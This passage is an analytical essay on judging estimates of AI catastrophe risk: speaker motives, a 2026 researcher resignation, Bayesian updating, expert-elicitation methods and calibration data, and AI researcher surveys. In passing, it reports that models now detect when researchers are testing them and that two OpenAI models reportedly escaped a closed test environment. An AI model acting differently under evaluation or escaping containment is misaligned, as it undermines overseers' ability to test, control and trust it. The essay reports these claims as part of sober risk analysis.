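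So the common suspicion that specialists exaggerate the risks in their own subject did not hold in the one comparison here that resembles AI risk. But the comparison is weak. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65 percent of all answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether experts can distinguish a 2 percent risk from a 10 percent one, and that difference makes up most of the gap between the panels' estimates and the AI leaders'.

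### Motives for stating a higher or lower number

Speakers can gain from giving a high risk estimate. It attracts attention, which Harford lists among the common reasons for making any prediction. It can also build support for regulation, which the speaker may want either to protect the public or to burden the company's rivals. And it makes the product sound powerful, because a company that says its next model might overthrow humanity is also telling customers and investors that the model will be extremely capable.

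Other pressures lower the number. Investors may not want to own a company that could face a ban or huge lawsuits, and employers rarely like staff to say that the firm's work could kill people. There is also pressure to seem respectable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei urges people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both treating doom as inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. That's sensible advice, but it gives people who follow it a reason to choose a number that sounds measured.

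Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* flags a conflict of interest for speakers who founded or lead companies building the most advanced AI. The page describes this as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. The flag is useful, but it doesn't show whether any bias would raise or lower a speaker's estimate, and for a chief executive that is unclear.

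The desire to influence policy is a particularly weak reason to dismiss an estimate. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) treats one researcher's warning as a pitch for government regulation. He did want regulation, but anyone who sincerely thought AI might kill everyone would want it too, so this is little evidence either way about his sincerity.

### The dispute over Jacob Coxon's resignation

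The researcher was Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 prompted Hubinger's post. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people viewed his announcement within days.

Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that, if anything, many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press to sound sensible while expressing fear in private (The Washington Times, 2026). Several people at the AI companies backed him in posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). One of them, Anna Wang of Anthropic, called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Dario Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which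 Anthropic would keep building.

Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's supporting post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a planned initial public offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

The charge of a planned campaign doesn't fit the facts well, because it would require a departing employee to accuse the company of irresponsibility just before the share sale. The episode also brought political trouble. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already proposing a ban on superintelligence. The share sale also can't explain estimates that predate it. Amodei was giving 10 to 25 percent in October 2023, and Hinton, who left Google that year to speak freely, gives a similar range and has no AI company to promote.

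A milder version of the charge is harder to rule out. Anthropic's reputation rests partly on taking AI risk seriously, so its staff may find it easier than staff elsewhere to give a high estimate in public. They could still be sincere, but the difference would affect whose estimates become public.

Coxon's claim about softened language is testimony about private conversations, so outsiders can't check it directly. But it is plausible, because Hinton has openly said that he gives a lower number than his own impression. If executives do the same, their true estimates are even further above the panels' medians than their public ones are. An anonymous survey of the same executives would be a good test. Until someone runs one, any correction to their public numbers would be guesswork.

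The size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence either. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, since the American public had turned against data centers in the meantime. He also describes an *availability cascade*, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true claims as easily as with false ones.

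### What giving up a job or shares shows

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he therefore no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI.

Giving up money is evidence of sincerity because an insincere person would be less willing to. Coxon's departure makes it likely that he believes what he wrote, and hard to believe that he was trying to raise Anthropic's share price. He could still have had another motive, since he gained a very large audience. His OpenAI shares probably matter little, because he criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

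The sacrifice is much weaker evidence that he is right, because people have given up careers and fortunes for false beliefs. It also isn't evidence of hidden misconduct. Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His worry that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later is a forecast.

The resignation most strongly supports Coxon's claim about his colleagues. He had worked with them, so he was in a position to know what they feared, and some of them then confirmed it under their own names. A forecaster can be fairly confident that many people building advanced AI are sincerely afraid of it, but it is unclear how well their fear matches the actual danger.

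Offering to make a sacrifice is weaker evidence of sincerity than making one. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance of humanity surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the share sale brings in billions. Thomas may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, so he gave up nothing by writing the post.

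### Comparing a high-risk world with a low-risk one

Selection and motive both come down to the same question about a remark: how much more probable is it if the risk is high than if it is low? The answer is the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what to do with it:

new odds = old odds × P(remark, if the risk is high) / P(remark, if the risk is low)

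Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 percent, then reads that a safety researcher has put it above 10 percent. The forecaster thinks the researcher had a 0.5 probability of making such a remark if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. Multiplying the old odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526, by 1.25 gives new odds of 0.0658, which is a probability of 0.0658/1.0658, or about 6.2 percent. The researcher's estimate is more than twice the forecaster's, but it raises the forecaster's by only about 1.2 percentage points.

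The speaker's motive affects the denominator of the ratio, which is the probability that a researcher would make the remark in a low-risk world. If the forecaster had set that probability at only 0.2, the ratio would have been 2.5 and the estimate would have risen to 11.6 percent. Suspecting that the company rewards alarming talk is a reason to raise the 0.2 to 0.4, which brings the estimate back down to 6.2 percent. Even proof that the remark was pure marketing would not be evidence that AI is safe, because it would only make the two probabilities equal and leave the estimate at 5 percent.

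An employer's disapproval can make an employee's public warning stronger evidence than the same warning from someone free to speak. This happens if the disapproval silences people who are slightly worried but not those who are very worried.

Selection bias arises when the forecaster chooses which remark to consider. AI companies employ thousands of people, so at least one of them was almost certain to say "over 10 percent", whether the risk is high or low. The likelihood ratio for *somebody* saying it is therefore close to 1. The ratio for a particular person saying it can be higher, but only if the forecaster would have paid attention to that person whatever they said. A repeated figure, such as Amodei's 25 percent, also has a ratio near 1.

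The calculation above also overstates the effect slightly, because "high" there means the catastrophe is certain to happen and "low" means it is certain not to. A researcher can't see the outcome, only signs of how dangerous things are. Suppose instead that the true risk is either 30 percent or 2 percent. A forecaster whose overall estimate is 5 percent must then give the 30 percent case a probability of about 0.107. The same ratio of 1.25 raises that to 0.130, and the overall estimate becomes 0.130 × 30 + 0.870 × 2, or about 5.7 percent instead of 6.2.

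A forecaster also can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios for everyone who speaks up, because that would be right only if each person had reached their view from different evidence. Zeteo lists nine people, including Coxon. Multiplying nine ratios of 1.25 would give about 7.5 and raise a 5 percent estimate to 28 percent. But these nine work or worked at a handful of companies, know much of the same research, and spoke within three days of one another, some in direct reply to Coxon or Hubinger.

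All of these probabilities are the forecaster's guesses, and the test can't make them precise. But it does require the forecaster to say what the speaker would have said if the risk were low, a step that is easy to forget after reading a frightening post.

### What insiders know

The best argument for giving insiders extra weight is that they have evidence other people lack. They use models months before the public does, and they hear about failures that may never appear in a company's reports. Coxon told Mills that models detecting when researchers are testing them, once science fiction, is now "just a daily fact" of the work. Forecasts based on published results always describe slightly old technology, which matters a great deal when it changes so fast.

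This concern extends beyond the few people whom reporters quote. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, and the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment. The signatories gave no probability of catastrophe, and they may not be typical of their colleagues. But attention-seeking by a few people does not easily explain why so many employees asked for their own industry to be able to slow down.

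Tetlock's work gives a reason for caution here, because access to classified information did not distinguish his better forecasters from his worse ones. Gardner and Tetlock argue that political forecasts stop improving once the forecaster knows about as much as an attentive newspaper reader. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because an analyst with a secret report on a foreign government must still guess what its leaders will decide, while an AI researcher can test an unreleased model directly. The nuclear experts' better scores also suggest that specialist knowledge helps with some technical risks.

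But knowing what AI can do is different from knowing whether it will cause a catastrophe. One way to see this is to split the risk into three parts, again with invented numbers. Suppose an outsider gives a 40 percent chance that someone builds superintelligence by a certain date, a 25 percent chance that humans then lose control of it, and a 50 percent chance that losing control kills more than a tenth of humanity:

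0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.05

An insider who has seen the next generation of models might have good reason to raise the 40 percent chance of superintelligence to 80 percent, which would double the total to 10 percent. Complete certainty that superintelligence is coming would raise the total only to 12.5 percent. To get to 25 percent, the insider must also be more pessimistic than the outsider about control or about what follows from losing it.

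Insiders know something about control because they see how well current safety methods work. But their direct experience is with systems that most of them don't consider the main danger. Hubinger calls the risk from present models low, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, as Scribner notes. Insiders must extrapolate from those systems to superintelligence, though they may be better placed than most to do so. A job at an AI company gives no obvious advantage in judging whether a loss of control would kill hundreds of millions of people. That depends on what goals such a system would have, how it might act and how well societies could defend themselves, and nobody has observed a case.

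A forecaster should therefore consider what an insider reports as well as the insider's number. Hubinger also wrote in his post that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. He leads the team that would have to carry out much of that plan, so he would know if a convincing one existed, and he would then be very unlikely to write an admission that doesn't help his employer. For a forecaster who had assumed there was such a plan, this admission is a better reason to raise the 25 percent chance of losing control than his estimate of "over 10 percent" is. A forecaster who had already assumed there was no plan should change the estimate very little.

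## What structured elicitation does and how well it is calibrated

A forecaster can only guess how much selection and motive have shaped a number that an AI leader gives on stage. Structured elicitation tries to prevent these biases by choosing the experts before anyone knows their answers. Some organisers also test the experts on questions with known answers. Those tests are the best evidence of how well experts judge their own uncertainty, and most judge it badly, even in their own fields.

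### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The survey of 24 AI risks used *Delphi*, a method that keeps the experts apart and collects their answers anonymously in rounds. The experts give reasons for their estimates and may revise their answers after reading everyone else's. If they still disagree at the end, the organisers can average their answers, as Colson and Cooke (2018) note in *Expert Elicitation*.

Anonymity protects against deference, because nobody knows which estimate came from the most eminent person on the panel. It also lets people change their minds without losing face. The feedback fills gaps in knowledge, since an expert who has overlooked some evidence may find it in someone else's reasons. But some people will move toward the middle answer just because it is the middle, so the estimates can converge without anyone learning anything. Even so, Rowe and Wright (1999) found in *The Delphi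 technique as a forecasting tool* that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. Many of those experiments used students, so they are weaker evidence about panels of specialists.

An *IDEA* exercise (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion among the experts. Each expert first investigates the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. Asking for the extremes first should discourage people from fixing on one number and drawing a narrow range around it. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, which can quickly reveal when two experts disagree only because they read the question differently. Each expert then makes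 a second private estimate, without pressure to agree, and the organisers average these second estimates.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. Their second estimates were better than their first, and the group averages almost always beat individual estimates. These results support discussion followed by averaging, but they don't show that IDEA works better than Delphi.

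*SHELF*, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgments but ends with one distribution that the whole group accepts. After the discussion, the facilitator asks what an impartial observer who had heard it would reasonably believe. The experts can still disagree with one another as long as they agree on what that observer would believe. The facilitator fits a distribution to their answer, explains what it implies and adjusts it if they object.

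SHELF's organisers want to avoid two faults of mechanical averaging. An average still includes an estimate that discussion reveals came from a misread study, and it counts the same data four times if four experts rely on them. However, a forceful member can steer the group's result, and Colson and Cooke warn that group methods don't always overcome such dynamics. A single agreed distribution can also hide disagreement, which a forecaster would want to know about if it were as wide as that among the AI researchers in ESPAI.

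### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's *classical model* deals with another error, giving a badly calibrated expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one. Each expert answers the target questions and a set of *seed questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers score the experts on the seed questions and use the scores to weight their answers to the target questions.

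Weighting experts by reputation doesn't seem to work, though it would be easier. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which the experts' rankings of one another reflected experience and publications but not accuracy. Weights based on citations can also produce badly calibrated combined estimates. These findings weaken the case for giving AI leaders' estimates extra weight because of their standing in the field.

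For each seed question an expert gives three numbers, the 5, 50 and 95 percent *quantiles*. She thinks the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the first, an even chance of being below the second and a 95 percent chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the true values should land in those bins in roughly these proportions:

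*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

Write *s* for the shares that actually landed in each bin over *N* seed questions. The calibration score is

P(χ²₃ > 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*))

The sum is zero when the observed shares equal the expected ones, and it increases as the differences between them grow. The symbol χ²₃ stands for a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge how large a mismatch luck alone would produce. Only three of the four bins' shares can vary freely, because all four must add up to 1. The score is therefore roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

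Take two experts who each answer 10 seed questions. For the first, three true values fall below the 5 percent quantile, two in each middle bin and three above the 95 percent quantile, so *s* is (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). The sum is

2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751

Multiplying by 2*N*, or 20, gives 15.0, and a chi-squared variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 15.0 with a probability of about 0.002. The second expert's shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). Her sum is 0.044, which multiplied by 20 is 0.89, and her score is about 0.83.

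The second expert's 90 percent intervals missed the true value twice, when one miss would be normal, yet this expert's score is the highest possible on 10 questions. A perfect match is impossible because it would require half a question in each outer bin. The score also penalizes errors that don't show up in a count of hits. If all 10 true values fell between an expert's 50 and 95 percent quantiles, all her intervals would contain the truth, but she would score only about 0.001 because all her medians were too low.

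An expert could protect herself by giving enormous intervals, so the model also has an *information score*, which rewards narrow ones. For each question the organisers take the smallest range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extend it by 10 percent at each end. If *r* is the fraction of that range in each of an expert's bins, her information on the question is

Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*)

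and her score is the average over the seed questions. Suppose the range is 0 to 100 on every question. The first expert always gives 35, 50 and 65, so *r* is (0.35, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35) and her information score is 0.79. The second always gives 25, 50 and 75 and scores 0.37.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her calibration and information scores. That is 0.0018 × 0.79, or about 0.0014, for the first expert and 0.83 × 0.37, or about 0.31, for the second. The first gets about half a percent of the total weight despite having twice the information score. In practice she would probably get none, because the usual version of the model sets a minimum calibration score and drops everyone below it. The organisers choose the minimum that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. The final answer is a weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions.

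Performance weighting can exclude most of a panel. Colson and Cooke describe a study of how invasive species harm the Great Lakes, in which nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006, before the official figures came out. Their calibration scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45, and two of the nine received all the weight. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for the plain average of all nine. The two combinations still gave similar middle estimates, and the main practical difference was that the plain average's 90 percent ranges were about a third wider.

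Surveys of AI researchers use little of this. ESPAI has no feedback, discussion or seed questions. Some forecasting panels do add discussion or recruit people with good track records. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) says expert surveys should be "sharply distinguished" from structured expert judgment, and advises against measuring uncertainty by mailing out questionnaires. Its standard is stricter than the definition of structured elicitation used so far.

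### How often experts' 90 percent intervals contain the truth

Experts in the classical model answer seed questions, so its users have built up a large record of how well specialists answer questions from their own fields. The first collection, *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008), covers 45 panels on subjects from nuclear safety to volcanoes and banking. Cooke and others later added newer studies, which are better documented and more uniform in design.

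Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, examined about 5,000 of the 90 percent intervals in the older data. Overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions, so no single correction would suit everyone. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 newer studies. Too many of the true values fell at the extremes of the experts' distributions.

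Nane and Cooke give the full results for one of these studies, on ice sheets. Twenty experts each answered 16 seed questions, giving 320 intervals in total. Between 54 and 60 percent of the intervals contained the true value, when 90 percent should have. The count is a range because the published figures are rounded, which leaves 19 borderline cases unclear. The best-calibrated expert missed once or twice in 16 questions, and the worst missed 12 or 13 times.

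Most experts across many fields also score poorly on calibration. In 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that 233 of 320 experts scored below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. Roughly one study in five had no expert above 0.05. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found nearly the same proportion below 0.05 in 45 of the published studies, at 75 percent of 453 experts.

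Overconfidence means that outcomes experts consider very unlikely happen more often than they expect. In the ice-sheet study, values should have fallen outside the 90 percent interval a tenth of the time, but did so at least four times as often. That is some reason to distrust very small probabilities, including a panel's 2 percent for AI catastrophe. But it doesn't show that 2 percent is too low. The surprises in these studies went in both directions, and Tetlock's doomsters gave dramatic events far too high a probability.

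The seed questions also ask for quantities, such as tonnes of fish, whereas an AI catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Cooke and Goossens describe a version of the model for yes-or-no events, in which experts sort events into bins labelled 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 90. But all the studies they report use quantiles. So the database shows that most experts draw their intervals too narrowly, but it doesn't show whether any of them can tell a 2 percent risk from a 10 percent one.

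### Performance weights against a plain average

If experts differ so much in calibration, giving the better ones more weight should improve the combined answer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises the results for the 45 older panels, in which performance weighting beat equal weighting on the seed questions 44 times. The same summary raises the obvious objection that Cooke and Goossens used the same questions and formula both to set the weights and to judge them.

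A fairer test sets the weights on some of the seed questions and judges them on the rest. The results are less one-sided.

| Test | Questions held back to judge the weights | Comparisons | Performance weights won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens, older panels | none | 45 | 44 |
| Colson and Cooke (2018), newer studies | none | 33 | 31 |
| Clemen (2008), older panels | one at a time | 14 | 9 |
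| Cooke (2008), older panels with 16 or more seeds | half | 26 | 20 |
| Colson and Cooke (2017), newer studies | a fifth | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, newer studies | a fifth | 49 | 42 |

Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked how well they worked on the question he had left out. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng later applied the same method to more of the older studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

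Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and they show why with a coin. One expert says that heads has a probability of 0.8, the other says 0.2, and the coin has landed heads and tails equally often. Weights based on how well each expert fits the record are equal, so the combined forecast is 0.5. Now remove one tail. The record contains one more head than tails, which makes the first expert four times as credible, and the combined probability of tails drops to

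(4/5) × 0.2 + (1/5) × 0.8 = 0.32

The test then scores this forecast against the omitted tail. Omitting a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always shift away from the omitted result. Over 10 tosses, this reduces the likelihood to about a hundredth of what the full record would give.

That reply explains some of the weak results, and holding back a larger share of the questions avoids much of the problem. Performance weights did better in the later tests. If neither method were better, 42 wins in 49 would have a probability of about two in ten million. The last two rows of the table aren't independent, because the 49 studies extend the set of 33. Still, Cooke invented the model and helped write both of those papers, and the analyses by people outside the group gave more mixed results.

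On the questions held back in the 49 studies, the plain averages were slightly better calibrated than the performance-weighted distributions, with average calibration scores of 0.54 and 0.43. Performance weighting still did better overall because its distributions were much narrower. A narrower range is valuable to someone planning sea defences, but a single probability for a yes-or-no event has no range to narrow, so a forecaster combining estimates of AI catastrophe may gain less from performance weighting.

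Much of the benefit may come from asking experts for full distributions. Cooke and colleagues compared middle estimates with the true values. The plain average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted combination of their distributions, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted one. They call these improvements of 46 and 65 percent, but the combinations reduced the error by about 32 and 39 percent. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore cut the remaining error by only about 12 percent.

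In one of their examples, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The average of the experts' medians was 533, and the true number was 200. The medians of both combined distributions were close to 200, because a few very high guesses raise the average of the medians far more than they raise the median of a combined distribution.

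Averaging the ends of the experts' intervals can produce a range that no expert considers likely. If one expert's 90 percent interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, the averaged interval runs from 5 to 6. In 18 of 33 studies, combinations made this way had calibration scores below 0.05. The lowest score for an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions was 0.04.

SHELF has had far less testing of this kind. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) applied SHELF, equal weighting and the classical model to one elicitation for a clinical trial. SHELF came out best, but a single elicitation can't show which procedure is better in general.

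### Too few seed questions, and seeds unlike the target

Most classical-model studies use about 10 seed questions, which critics think is too few. An overconfident expert whose 90 percent intervals contain the truth only 70 percent of the time still has a 38 percent chance of missing no more than two questions in 10, which would make her look well calibrated. Conversely, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7 percent chance of missing three or more, according to Colson and Cooke's 2018 article. Bolger and Rowe calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

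Defenders answer that real experts differ by much more than that. In the 33 newer studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. That ratio exaggerates the differences in skill, because the score is very sensitive to a few misses. In the worked example above, four extra misses reduced the score by a factor of more than 400.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the experts in each of their 49 studies differed only by luck. They randomly reassigned the answers to each seed question among the panel members, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel should look like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of its shuffled versions, when luck alone would produce two or three such cases. They estimate that luck might be enough to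 explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. So 10 questions are often enough to identify the very bad experts, though not to rank two good ones.

Errors can also depend more on the question than on the expert. In the ice-sheet study, differences between questions explained 55 percent of the variation in where the true values fell relative to the experts' estimates, while differences between experts explained about 2 percent. On one question, the true value fell below the 5 percent quantile for 15 of the 20 experts. Averaging the experts or choosing the best one does little to correct a mistake that nearly all of them make.

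Calleo shows that related seed questions also distort the calibration scores. The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one unexpected event can spoil many answers at once. In simulations with 100 strongly related seeds, 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5 percent should have. In three studies of political violence, terrorism and oil, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Correcting for this does not eliminate the overconfidence, however. Even if each study's seeds counted as only half as many independent questions, 52 percent of the 453 experts would still score below 0.05.

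Calleo's simulations also tested the weights on new questions. The usual version of the model, which drops experts below the best-scoring threshold, had errors between 6 percent lower and 1 percent higher than those of a plain average. A version that kept every expert and weighted them by score had errors 13 to 19 percent lower. Concentrating the weight on one or two experts apparently lost much of the benefit of having a panel.

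Seed questions for AI experts would probably be related in this way. An organiser might ask about next year's benchmark scores, the number of security incidents and the revenue of the leading companies, all of which depend on how fast AI improves. An expert who misjudged the pace would get most of them wrong. A good result on 20 such questions would therefore be weaker evidence of skill than the same result on 20 unrelated questions.

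The hardest objection to answer is that the seeds may not resemble the target. Cooke and Goossens accept that answering almanac questions well doesn't predict accuracy in an expert's own field, so they insist on seeds from that field. But organisers use experts because they can't observe the target. Only two of the 45 older studies ever obtained the true values of their target quantities, and none of the 33 newer ones did. Holding back some of the seeds tests whether performance on seeds predicts performance on other seeds, but whether it also predicts performance on the target is a matter of judgment.

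For many subjects that judgment is reasonable. Toxicologists have measured how toxic chemicals are to other species, and an expert who predicts those measurements well probably has useful views on humans, though nobody runs such experiments on people. Cooke and Goossens contrast this with questions about the inclinations of a god, on which nobody counts as an expert because no relevant measurements exist. AI catastrophe lies between the two. Researchers can measure how current models behave in safety tests, but the insiders themselves say the main danger is from systems that nobody has built.

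Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually list the ways a system might fail, but no such list exists for general-purpose AI. They also name the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists as an obstacle to modelling its risks. Colson and Cooke (2018) raise a related concern, that there may be no predictive expertise when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on the decisions of companies and governments as well as on the technology.

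If nobody can find seeds that the parties accept as relevant, Cooke and Goossens advise the organisers to abandon performance weights and aim for something more modest, such as a census of what the expert community thinks. A survey of AI researchers can provide that, but its median has not been tested for accuracy.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes *reciprocal scoring* as a partial substitute for the missing outcomes. Organisers divide forecasters with excellent records into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The score is available within days, even for a question about 2050. It should reward careful thought, because the best way to predict what a thoughtful team will conclude is to work out the answer. Karger and colleagues treat the score as an imperfect proxy for accuracy. If both teams share a false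 assumption about AI, both can still score well.

### The Good Judgment Project

Evidence on yes-or-no events comes mainly from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led. It won a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date, and the organisers calculated their Brier scores. The project also randomly assigned people to different conditions, so it could measure what each step contributed.

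Training helped a little. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that a lesson of about an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years. The lesson taught people to start from how often similar events had happened and to watch for common biases. A 10 percent improvement would reduce a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18.

Working in teams helped more. *Psychological strategies for winning a geopolitical forecasting tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) found that people who could share information and argue about their reasons were better calibrated than those who worked alone, and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals in the first year. The organisers then put the top 2 percent of forecasters,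 the *superforecasters*, into their own teams, which did better still.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, with polls in which teams state probabilities. Small groups of elite forecasters beat larger ordinary crowds under both systems, so the gains from selecting people didn't depend on which one was used. The two systems were about equally accurate. Colson and Cooke's 2017 paper cites the project's success as support for performance weighting, although the project used very different questions and methods.

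In the project's last step, statistical algorithms gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then moved the average away from 50 percent. The second adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several people each say 70 percent for different reasons, someone who knew all those reasons would be more confident than any of them. One method is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 2, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 84 percent.

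Applied to AI risk, the same adjustment would turn 5 percent into about 0.3 percent. That would be right only if the forecasters had independent reasons for thinking a catastrophe unlikely. If they all rely on the same few arguments, the adjusted estimate expresses more confidence than their evidence supports. The project could choose its adjustments by checking them against hundreds of questions with known outcomes, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe.

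### No direct comparison with public statements

No published study appears to have compared experts' casual public statements with the same experts' judgments under a structured procedure, so the case for preferring structured answers rests on indirect evidence. Second estimates after discussion beat first estimates, teams beat individuals, training improves scores, and full distributions beat best guesses.

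All of these experiments compare one fairly careful answer with another. Even an untrained volunteer working alone in the Good Judgment Project had a defined event, a deadline and the knowledge that someone would check the result. A leader asked for a p(doom) on stage usually has none of these. The gap between a stage remark and a structured answer could well be larger than the tournament's gains of 6 to 23 percent, but nobody has measured it. These results also don't show whether casual estimates tend to be too high or too low, so they give no reason to think that a leader who says 25 percent would say 5 percent after a Delphi study.

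If AI leaders agreed to take part, researchers could test directly whether structured elicitation improves their forecasts on questions that resolve soon. Researchers could collect the leaders' public predictions about the next year's models, put the same questions to the same people under an IDEA or Delphi procedure before the outcomes were known, and later compare both sets of answers with what happened. For AI catastrophe, the same exercise could show only whether the leaders' estimates change when someone defines the event and asks them to write down their reasons.

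## Judging the surveys of AI researchers

A survey can show what members of a profession believe if the organisers reached the right people and asked them something definite, but without discussion or seed questions it can't show that the respondents are good forecasters. Before using a survey's number, a forecaster should therefore find out whom the organisers invited, who answered, how the question was worded, what form answers had to take, which summary statistic was reported and when the survey took place.

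ESPAI deserves the closest look because its 5 percent figure is the obvious one to compare with the leaders' estimates. AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time.

### Whom AI Impacts invited and who answered

For the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tried to invite everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066. After 1,607 messages failed, 18,459 potential participants remained, and 2,778 of them (15 percent) took part. A pilot had shown that offering $50 increased responses, so they offered it to everyone.

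An outsider could rebuild ESPAI's list of researchers, and the organisers could not favour people whose views they liked. But the list uses publication as the measure of expertise. Half of the respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less, and company staff whose work stays secret would not appear on the list. ESPAI therefore measures opinion among publishing researchers and is a poor guide to what Amodei's or Hubinger's colleagues think.

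Most criticism concerns the 85 percent who didn't answer. In an online discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano asked critics how large they thought the resulting bias might be. About 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In his example, if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, the true share would be only about 20 percent.

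Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies to such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15 percent is an ordinary response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26 percent, but about 10 percent is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and another large survey of AI researchers got only 4 percent. ESPAI's response rate was therefore as high as could be expected, but its sample could still be biased.

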